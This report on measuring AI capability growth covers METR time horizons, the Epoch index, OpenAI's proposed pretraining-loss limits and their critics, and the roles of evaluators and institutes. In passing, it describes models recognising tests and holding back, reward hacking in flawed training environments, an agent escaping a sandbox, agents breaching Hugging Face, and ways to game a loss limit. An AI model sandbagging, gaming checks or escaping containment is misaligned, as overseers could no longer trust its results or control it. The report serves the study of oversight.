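| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 12% | 1.0 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | 2.0 |
| R | 82% | not taken | 1.5 |
| S | not taken | 73% | 2.5 |

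The score on the easy test is σ(C), so P has a capability of 1 and Q has a capability of 2. Q scored 50% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is also 2. P scored 12% on it, so the slope α must be 2, because σ(2(1 − 2)) is 12%. S's 73% on the hard test then corresponds to a capability of 2.5, and R's 82% on the easy test corresponds to 1.5. S is one unit ahead of R, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that R would score about 27% on the hard test, which anyone with access to R can check.

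Ho and colleagues estimated all the parameters together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the resulting index (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When they converted the index into time horizons, the horizons grew by a factor of 7.6 a year, doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's figure. They fitted the conversion to METR's data, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

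More recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main finding. On a measure like the Epoch index, capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

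Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, which falls within the interval. In its filing to go public, the company said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

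The two measures are also a little hard to reconcile. If Ho and colleagues' conversion still holds, doubling the pace on the index should halve the doubling time of the horizon. But METR's figure for public models in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is longer than the 89 days it had measured for models since 2024. The measures may not conflict, because the task suites differ and Anthropic's unreleased models may have improved faster than public ones.

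A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. They accept that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. A model with a middling index score could be excellent at finding software flaws, so the index would be the wrong measure for a government worried about hacking.

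### Tests for particular dangers

Hacking is probably the easiest danger to test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the evaluator hides a string of text inside a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model passes if it retrieves the string, which leaves little room for dispute about the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has built Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. METR switched to it in January, so a state institute and a private evaluator can now run the same test in the same software.

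Evaluators can't let a model help build a pathogen to see whether it works, so they use substitutes to test biological capabilities. They ask written questions about laboratory problems, or have novices attempt harmless procedures with and without a model's help. A high score on the questions shows that the model has the knowledge, but a novice may still be unable to use that knowledge. Trials with people resemble the real threat more closely but take much longer. Inconclusive results can still prompt precautions, as they did for the developers who added safeguards in 2025.

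Automated AI research differs from the other dangers because it would speed them all up. METR's task of designing evaluations is one test for it, and the companies' own work provides another kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's coding agents perform inside its laboratories. Their success varied by task in a way that a single average would have hidden. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

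### Getting a model's best work

An evaluation shows what a model did with a particular set of tools, instructions and budget, and someone else may get better results from the same model. When METR moved its evaluations to new software, Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both the old and new setups. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in the old setup and 78 in the new one, and it scored significantly better in the old. For most models the difference was small. METR tries to limit the problem by tuning the scaffold on a separate set of tasks and checking that the model had a large enough budget. But even a careful evaluator can only establish that a model is at least as capable as its results show. A rule can allow for this with a threshold somewhat below the level that causes concern.

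Evaluators find it harder to allow for a model that recognises the test, as models increasingly do. A model that deliberately held back would look just like a weak one, and more attempts would not help if it held back every time. METR's reviewers look for models that cheat to pass, but cheating leaves a trace in the record of the run. Evaluators can also compare test results with performance in ordinary use, and unexpectedly better performance in use would be a warning, but they can only do this once ordinary use has begun. Measurements of training compute are not affected by a model holding back.

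Developers can also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that an earlier version of METR's task suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then decided the ranking, so passing one or two more would raise a model's time horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 were capture-the-flag exercises and machine-learning jobs, which developers train for anyway because customers pay for those skills. The paper argued that the chart may not generalise to skills developers are not working on, but it did not accuse anyone of cheating. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train on the answers but does not prevent training on similar tasks. This matters less to a regulator concerned with hacking, since training hard on hacking exercises does make a model better at hacking.

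### Scores and real work

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared charts of AI capability with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated the time horizon, the length of task that models complete with 80% success, at about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates for the same models converted from the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts implied. Naam attributes these differences to task selection, because benchmarks that a program can grade leave out the messiness of ordinary work.

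Using an 80% success rate makes the gap look bigger. If a quarter of the tasks that employees give an agent are impossible, or too vague for anyone to finish, no model can reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this and other objections. The gap is smaller near 50%, but still more than tenfold. OpenAI's agents completed almost half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, while METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra can complete half of tasks that take about a week.

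METR had already said much of this. On its method page, it warns that its tasks are "much cleaner" than most paid work, that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. It adds that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the open-ended tasks in the November update and was not surprised that models fell short on them. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

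How much the gap matters depends on the danger. An attempt to break into a server either succeeds or fails, and untidy code can still succeed, so a score from an automatic check may be a fair guide to a model's ability. Running a research programme requires choosing what to work on and noticing when a result is wrong, so a horizon measured on checkable tasks could greatly overstate a model's ability. Records of real work would help correct for that, but only the companies have them. Naam praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and called on Anthropic, which had released far less, to do the same.

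## The case for a shared limit on pretraining loss

Since at least 2019, OpenAI has tracked how well its pretrained models predict text, but it kept the scores private. On 22 November 2026 it published them for models from GPT-3.5 onward, along with a proposal by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that developers agree on "common limits" based on this score and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

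Pretraining loss has practical advantages over the other two measures. It falls when a developer finds better algorithms or data, whereas a count of operations does not reflect those improvements. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and nobody has to keep writing harder questions as models improve. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee who thought loss was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain a large part of the recent acceleration.

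### Prediction and compression

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He treats prediction as equivalent to compression, a standard result in information theory. The better a model predicts a text, the smaller the text can be compressed. A suitable code can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a token given a probability of 50% takes one bit and one given 1% takes almost seven.

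Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, is the same quantity averaged over the text, with natural logarithms instead of base 2. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. OpenAI's term "log-perplexity" means the same thing, since perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A million tokens would compress to about 179 kilobytes at a loss of 0.99 and about 137 kilobytes at 0.76.

A smaller file should mean a more capable model, because real text has many places where predicting the next tokens well requires some reasoning. Suppose a program contains a sorting function, then a test with an unsorted list, and the next few tokens are the expected result. A model that can work out the sorted list will predict those tokens with near certainty, while one that has learned only which symbols tend to occur together will give them a much lower probability.

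Pretraining data is full of brackets, indentation and common words that even weak models predict easily, so an important gain may barely change the average loss. If a model's probability for one correct token in a hundred rises from 1% to 90%, with the rest unchanged, its loss falls by only 0.045. Raising the probability of every correct token by a factor of 1.046 lowers the loss by the same amount. The same fall in loss can therefore mean that a model has learned to do something new or that it has become slightly better at everything. Mowshowitz's post quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

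### What OpenAI's figures show

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of its own internal code, which it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model, at about 0.76, started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Extrapolating from this, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them today. (A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.)

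METR quickly published an analysis of the data, which covered 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit at the edge of Pachocki's window. Pachocki also thinks it is conceivable that pretraining will see many fundamental advances in quick succession as soon as 2027.

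The change of pace is striking partly because it followed a plateau. According to Mowshowitz's post, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and the decline resumed with GPT-5.3. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but thinks that anyone who sees a more lasting acceleration should have to rule it out first.

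If OpenAI was catching up, the steep decline may end once the backlog is used up, and the window may be further away than METR's line suggests. We can't tell from the published figures, because the later line covers only about nine months of releases from one company. Raschka (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026) would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help show how much of the improvement came from bigger runs.

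The measurements may also mislead. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, and that newer models might do better on this test because their developers train them more heavily on code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the three sets of scores correlated strongly. That makes it less likely that code is a misleading test, though the sample included none of OpenAI's closed models.

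OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o and its successors would look a little worse relative to GPT-4 than they really are, and the tokenizer change would account for part of the flat stretch. The same error could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

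### The common limits

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and states concretely what developers must achieve before going beyond it. Later limits would follow the same pattern. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Developers use these monitors to look for signs of deception or other misconduct in the chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects the main existing methods of auditing models to become less reliable, and expects models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained. He also proposes shared norms for evaluating new models and for challenging a developer's argument that its models are safe.

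A loss limit has some appeal here because evaluators already worry that a model could recognise a capability test and hold back. Holding back is presumably harder for a raw pretrained model predicting ordinary unseen code, since it was trained only to predict such text. Pachocki also points out that perplexity would work as a benchmark no matter how much of the research AI was doing.

On 30 November, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman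 called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and would base the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do.

The argument for a shared rule is that if only the cautious companies stop, they fall behind the others. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for training), and said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Altman also connected the proposal to the White House Accord, under which AI companies had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices.

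The proposal is still very incomplete. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. When critics raised technical problems with Pachocki's essay, several OpenAI employees replied that it was not a specific proposal (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). That is fair enough for a first essay, but it has left both supporters and critics to guess at the rule they were assessing.

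### Comparing one company with another

Companies use different tokenizers, and loss per token depends on how much text each token contains. Take two companies whose models process the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 | 0.80 nats | 200 nats | 0.20 nats |
| Company B | 320 | 0.625 nats | 200 nats | 0.20 nats |

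The models predict the text equally well and would compress it to the same size. But under a limit of 0.70 nats per token, company B would have to stop and company A could continue. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic is in B's position, because its tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If the limit were applied per token, it would therefore restrict Anthropic before OpenAI.

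Dividing by bytes removes this problem, since the number of bytes does not depend on the tokenizer. OpenAI's employees said such an adjustment was not hard to make, and Ivanov made one to compare models from different developers. Davidmanheim's complaint was more that a company that wants rivals to join a common rule in good faith should not leave them to explain why its first version is unfair to them.

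The choice of text is the other obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, and one company's code may be more repetitive than the other's. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, but Kaplan says only the slopes can be compared with OpenAI's, not the levels. A shared limit therefore requires companies to measure loss on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover believe a reasonable third party could make such a text fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

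Under a limit on pretraining loss, companies would want their models to look less capable, which reverses the usual incentive in AI testing. A company benefits if questions from an ordinary benchmark leak into its training data, but a leak of the test text would lower its model's loss and bring it closer to the limit. Companies might therefore be tempted to exclude text similar to the test from their training data, or to worsen their scores in some other way.

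### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, developers can easily distort it, and limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

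To support the first point he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic adapted this index from Epoch's and added many of its own benchmarks, and notes titled *Epoch AI* warn that its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Oaoage reproduces Kaplan's figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
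| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the more capable model. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

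*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread begun in 2024, traces the 2024 speed-up on Epoch's public index to OpenAI's models in particular. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat in that period, so a regulator watching only the loss would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

Pachocki anticipated this objection in his essay. He acknowledged that the measure does not account for advances outside pretraining, and that letting a model reason at length does not reduce its perplexity. He proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's figures are therefore a strong argument against using loss alone, but a weaker one against Pachocki's proposal, which does not specify the other measurements.

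Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and the loss of its underlying pretrained model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3. Progress at fixed loss was therefore 52% as fast, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

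If this carries over to the leading companies, a year's worth of progress would take about two years under a loss limit, with a range of 16 months to almost three years. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, because developers in the period studied could improve both pretraining and everything after it. Under a limit, they would put more money and talent into what remained legal, and progress might slow by much less than half. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build something smarter despite the limit.

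Kaplan wrote that a shift toward more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are simulated tasks with a way of scoring the result. If the scoring is flawed, the model may learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, and then do the same in real work. Anthropic has thousands of these environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).

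Kaplan differs most from Larsen and colleagues on this point. They consider the proposal incomplete because it leaves out later training, but they think a partial limit is better than none and expect that companies could add further limits once a first standard existed. If Kaplan is right about the risks of reinforcement learning, a partial limit might slow the safer part of development and speed up the riskier part. Neither side has measured that trade-off, which would depend on how quickly companies added the further limits.

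### Gaming the limit, and saving up progress

Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example of how a developer could game the limit. The developer could build an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z, by giving every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the loss infinite, and the model would pass any limit.

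A developer could also raise its model's measured loss more subtly, by making the model spread a tenth of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The probability of a typical correct token would fall by about a tenth, and the loss would rise by up to 0.105, since −ln 0.9 = 0.105. A model at 0.70 would then score about 0.80. Its most likely next token would stay the same, and the developer could undo the change in a moment. Kaplan likewise argues that adjustments to training or to the test format can raise the measured loss at almost no cost without weakening the model.

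An auditor could catch crude attempts to game the limit. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code, inspect the data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. They are less confident about cases where it is unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have good technical reasons to switch from predicting one token at a time to predicting several, or to adopt an unusual tokenizer. The model's loss would change, and an auditor would have to decide whether to adjust for it.

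Developers could game a limit on loss, but how serious this is depends on the alternative. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it was surely easy to worsen perplexity while barely harming the capabilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that deliberately sabotaging a model's performance on a known dataset would be trivial, but that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Larsen and colleagues also consider loss less open to abuse than a promise to write a viable safety case, because loss is at least a concrete number.

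A limit on finished models would also let research continue, so improvements could build up unused. Lifland sees the same weakness in delaying training runs. The AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Lifland work, calls the unused improvements an overhang, which could cause a sudden jump in capability if the limit ended or a company broke it. Stein-Perlman expects that the pause would probably end suddenly if China stole the unused methods.

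Larsen and colleagues still conclude that a limit would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals. They analysed a simple version in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They argue that even a temporary limit provides extra time, and that the overhang makes things worse overall only if the harm from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of that time. Their preferred schemes, which are to cap research compute and to delay companies' use of new models for research, have overhangs too. For example, a company released from a compute cap could immediately move its chips back to capability research. They would support Pachocki's idea much more strongly if it also restricted progress on pretraining algorithms, and they want an independent third party to judge compliance.

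### Replacing one number with several

Kaplan's answer is to track other quantities alongside pretraining loss. 凤凰网 lists the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability would have caught o3. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring directly addresses the danger behind Pachocki's milestone, since a model that can do this is a problem at any level of loss. Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research is meant to help prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, which Kaplan says developers must avoid.

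Kaplan thinks these measures could support a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a waiting period after a developer finishes training a new model. He also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Lorica (2026), writing from outside the companies, reaches a similar view in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. He would give at least as much attention to AI's share of development work and to progress in monitoring as to the usual performance scores.

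A set of measures is harder to game than one number, because a developer would have to distort all of them consistently, but it is also harder to turn into a rule. Someone has to decide what happens when the loss is below its limit, the capability score has jumped and the monitoring test is inconclusive, which may well be the normal case. Capability scores also come too late to prevent a training run, and they depend on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests.

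Both approaches are vague about what would allow development to resume. Pachocki names a kind of milestone but no test for whether developers have reached it. Loss cannot keep falling indefinitely, because some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, but Pachocki says the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Developers setting a series of limits therefore cannot tell how many steps remain. Kaplan describes his own evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a solid science of alignment. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue, even if it is. In that case, a limit meant to be temporary would either last much longer than developers expected or give way to commercial pressure.

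## Who should produce the measurements that governments rely on

METR and Epoch AI, both nonprofits, produce the best-known measures of AI capability growth. Developers hold most of the other data, such as pretraining losses and records of how their own staff use the models. A government that wants to base a rule on these numbers can accept them without checking, or it can rely on a scientific panel representing every country or a state institute that runs its own tests.

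### A scientific panel for every country

The first argument for a universal panel is that few governments can check claims about frontier models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's 40-member body, found in its preliminary report that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess these models. Without a shared source of measurements, governments that lack this expertise have to rely on what companies or larger powers choose to tell them.

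States that distrust each other may also find such a panel easier to believe. Its members include two people from the United States, two from China, one from Russia and one from Iran. The UN General Assembly requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the panel elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. The UN picked the members from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three of its bodies, according to the Inquirer. They come from companies, governments and universities, as Minkara notes, but each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

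The panel first met in March 2026 and published its report on 1 July. It relies on other people's measurements of the pace of growth. It cites "one study" for its claim that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a range that fits METR's figures. Some press accounts turned this into a doubling of "task complexity", which is a broader claim. The panel adapted its main chart, which shows growth speeding up since 2024, from Epoch AI's analysis of its own index and METR's time horizons.

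A government that uses the UN's figure instead of METR's is still relying on METR's measurement, which the UN's panel of 40 scientists endorsed. The endorsement adds some credibility because the panel could have rejected the figure. But if METR has misjudged how difficulty rises with task length, as Fithian argued, the UN's figure has the same error.

The report also became outdated quickly. It predicted that AI agents would "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks, and METR's estimate had reached a working week by November. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report will inform the Global Dialogue in May 2027. If task lengths keep doubling at the rates the panel gives, models will by then complete tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as long as in July 2026.

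The most useful part of the report is probably its account of why measurement lags behind. Some reasons are familiar, such as benchmarks that have become too easy and models that recognise a test. Another is that companies design most of the safety tests by which others judge them, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The "evidence challenge" described on its web page is the "evidence dilemma" of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the panel cites. The panel recommends tests in realistic working environments, but warns that few organisations have invested enough to build them. It also recommends more research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release.

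The panel can publish thematic briefs between annual reports. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first, which appeared on 21 September. The brief dealt with an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that stopping the agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. Assessing an incident within months is fast by UN standards, but the panel's members were again assessing something that others had observed.

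No frontier developer is likely to measure well how models perform in underrepresented languages. According to a second brief, the UN Innovation Network's November summary *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, models perform much worse in many of these languages, and users can get around the safeguards more easily in some of them. Countries can measure how models perform in their own languages by building tests with native speakers, which doesn't require a frontier model or a supercomputer.

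The panel's political support is uneven. A US representative named Lovelace objected to its appointment, saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent. Since most frontier developers are American, the panel will have trouble getting unpublished data if the US government stays hostile. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones, and that bodies lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

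The mandate also leaves a gap in one of the measurements governments care about most. The General Assembly excluded military matters, so the panel considers itself barred from assessing the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where that concerns the military domain.

### Two other international yardsticks

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject. Independent experts write it, with Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France, according to the UK government. The second full report followed in February 2026, so it too is roughly annual. It reviews benchmark results, experiments and incidents, and describes what models can and cannot do and how strong the evidence is. This can help a minister understand the subject, but a regulator could not use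 the report to set a threshold because it doesn't give models a grade or index score.

Bengio leads both reports, and the UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, grades AI capability. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025, compare AI with people in nine areas, including language, problem solving, vision and the manipulation of objects. Experts assign AI a level from one to five in each area, where five means roughly that it matches the full range of human ability. The scale is easy to explain to an education or labour ministry, and it covers physical skills that METR and Epoch do not measure. But it is much too coarse to show growth over a few months, because a model could become far better at finding software flaws without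 moving up a level in any area.

### National institutes and their joint tests

A state institute can run tests itself. It can also work with classified information about weapons, which a private evaluator usually can't, and it answers to the government that will use the results. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CAISI, its American counterpart, relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

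These institutes work together in the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has run joint tests since November 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a February 2025 test, led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, of how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

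The network's third and largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Nine of the ten members took part, and the list of participants does not include the United States.

UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes an exercise in which Singapore led one half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents on about 1,500 tasks, with about 1,200 software tools, in nine languages including English and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people in the participating countries checked the judgements. The agents passed about 40% of the time in English and usually a little less in other languages. The best pass rates in an earlier exercise with ordinary conversations were around 99%, although the models and topics were different.

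The two models used as judges disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient. If a judge was wrong in 23% of cases, always in the agents' favour, a true pass rate of 40% would be measured as 63%. This problem affects other evaluations too, because evaluators increasingly use models as judges instead of people, who are slow and expensive.

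In the other half, institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia gave two open models the same hacking tasks and varied the settings. One model became less accurate when the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. Those tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have caused some of the failures.

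The institutes were studying test methods and did not name the models, so nobody can use the results to show how fast capabilities are growing. The results do show why two honest institutes could test the same model and report different scores. If two governments want a shared number, they first have to agree on the settings, the budget and the judge.

In 2026 the network started writing such agreements down. The UK government had announced after the San Diego meeting that Britain had become the network's coordinator, and members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed their first guidance document. It explains how outside evaluators should define what they are measuring, keep results comparable, get a model's best performance and record what they did.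 Singapore's institute discusses in a companion piece how to test a whole system, including its tools and surroundings, instead of the model alone. Agents are the next priority.

The guidance is voluntary. The network does not yet publish a common measure of capability, and China is not a member. In 2025 the American government refocused CAISI on national security, and its tasks now include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. The Chinese government would presumably not accept CAISI's verdict on a Chinese model, and the American government would be just as wary of a Chinese institute.

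### Private evaluators and the developers themselves

Developers can measure things that nobody else can. They can record the loss during pretraining, test unfinished versions every day, and see how a model performs in millions of real conversations. They know which tools help it perform best. An outsider who starts testing a few weeks before release will learn only part of this.

Developers also have the most to gain from a reassuring result. Hurel and colleagues say that the industry's pace and commercial pressures may give even well-intentioned developers blind spots. A threshold with legal consequences would add to the pressure, since a company would face more of them the further its model exceeded the threshold.

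Private evaluators are supposed to correct for this. They specialise, with Apollo Research looking for models that covertly pursue goals of their own and Irregular concentrating on hacking. METR has kept up a public series since 2025 that governments and the UN panel both use, and no state institute has matched it. An evaluator of this kind can publish a result that embarrasses a company or a government if it can do without their cooperation. Many can't easily do without it, because they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and some need its money.

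Researchers without an agreement have even less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a review of seven companies' policies, points out that a company can restrict the accounts researchers need and many companies block requests that might uncover a safety problem.

No single body can do all of this work. Developers have to produce the figures that depend on training records, and someone with no stake in the results has to check them. A private evaluator could check them for a voluntary standard, but a state institute is the more natural choice for a law because it can keep secrets and a court can review its decisions. The UN panel could then tell other countries how far to trust the results, if it has seen the evidence. Any checker needs access to more information than the public has.

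### What different kinds of access can establish

Hurel and colleagues wrote their study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google funded the study, which distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as its raw reasoning, and the ability to train it a little further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data.

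The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. A high rating means the access is a main route for an attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table applies the matrix to five kinds of access that testers ask for.

| Access | What a tester can establish | Main security risks |
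|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | What users can get the model to do, and whether its safeguards resist attack | High for bypassing safeguards, medium for theft by copying outputs |
| Model without safeguards | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | No separate rating; high for tampering and weaponisation if the tester can alter the model |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model noticed the test or considered deceiving someone | Same ratings as the ordinary interface |
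| Weights and internal activity | Whether the model has abilities or intentions that its answers do not reveal | High for theft and accidental exposure |
| Internal records | How the developer trained and tested the model, and whether its claims hold up | High for accidental exposure; for training data, also high for rebuilding the model's capabilities |

If a tester using the ordinary interface asks a model for help with a cyberattack and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the ability, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone might steal the weights, because a thief can remove the filter. The post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* therefore argues that evaluators should get somewhat deeper access than users will have, such as a version of the model without filters or harmlessness training. If evaluators still can't find a dangerous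 ability, users are less likely to find it.

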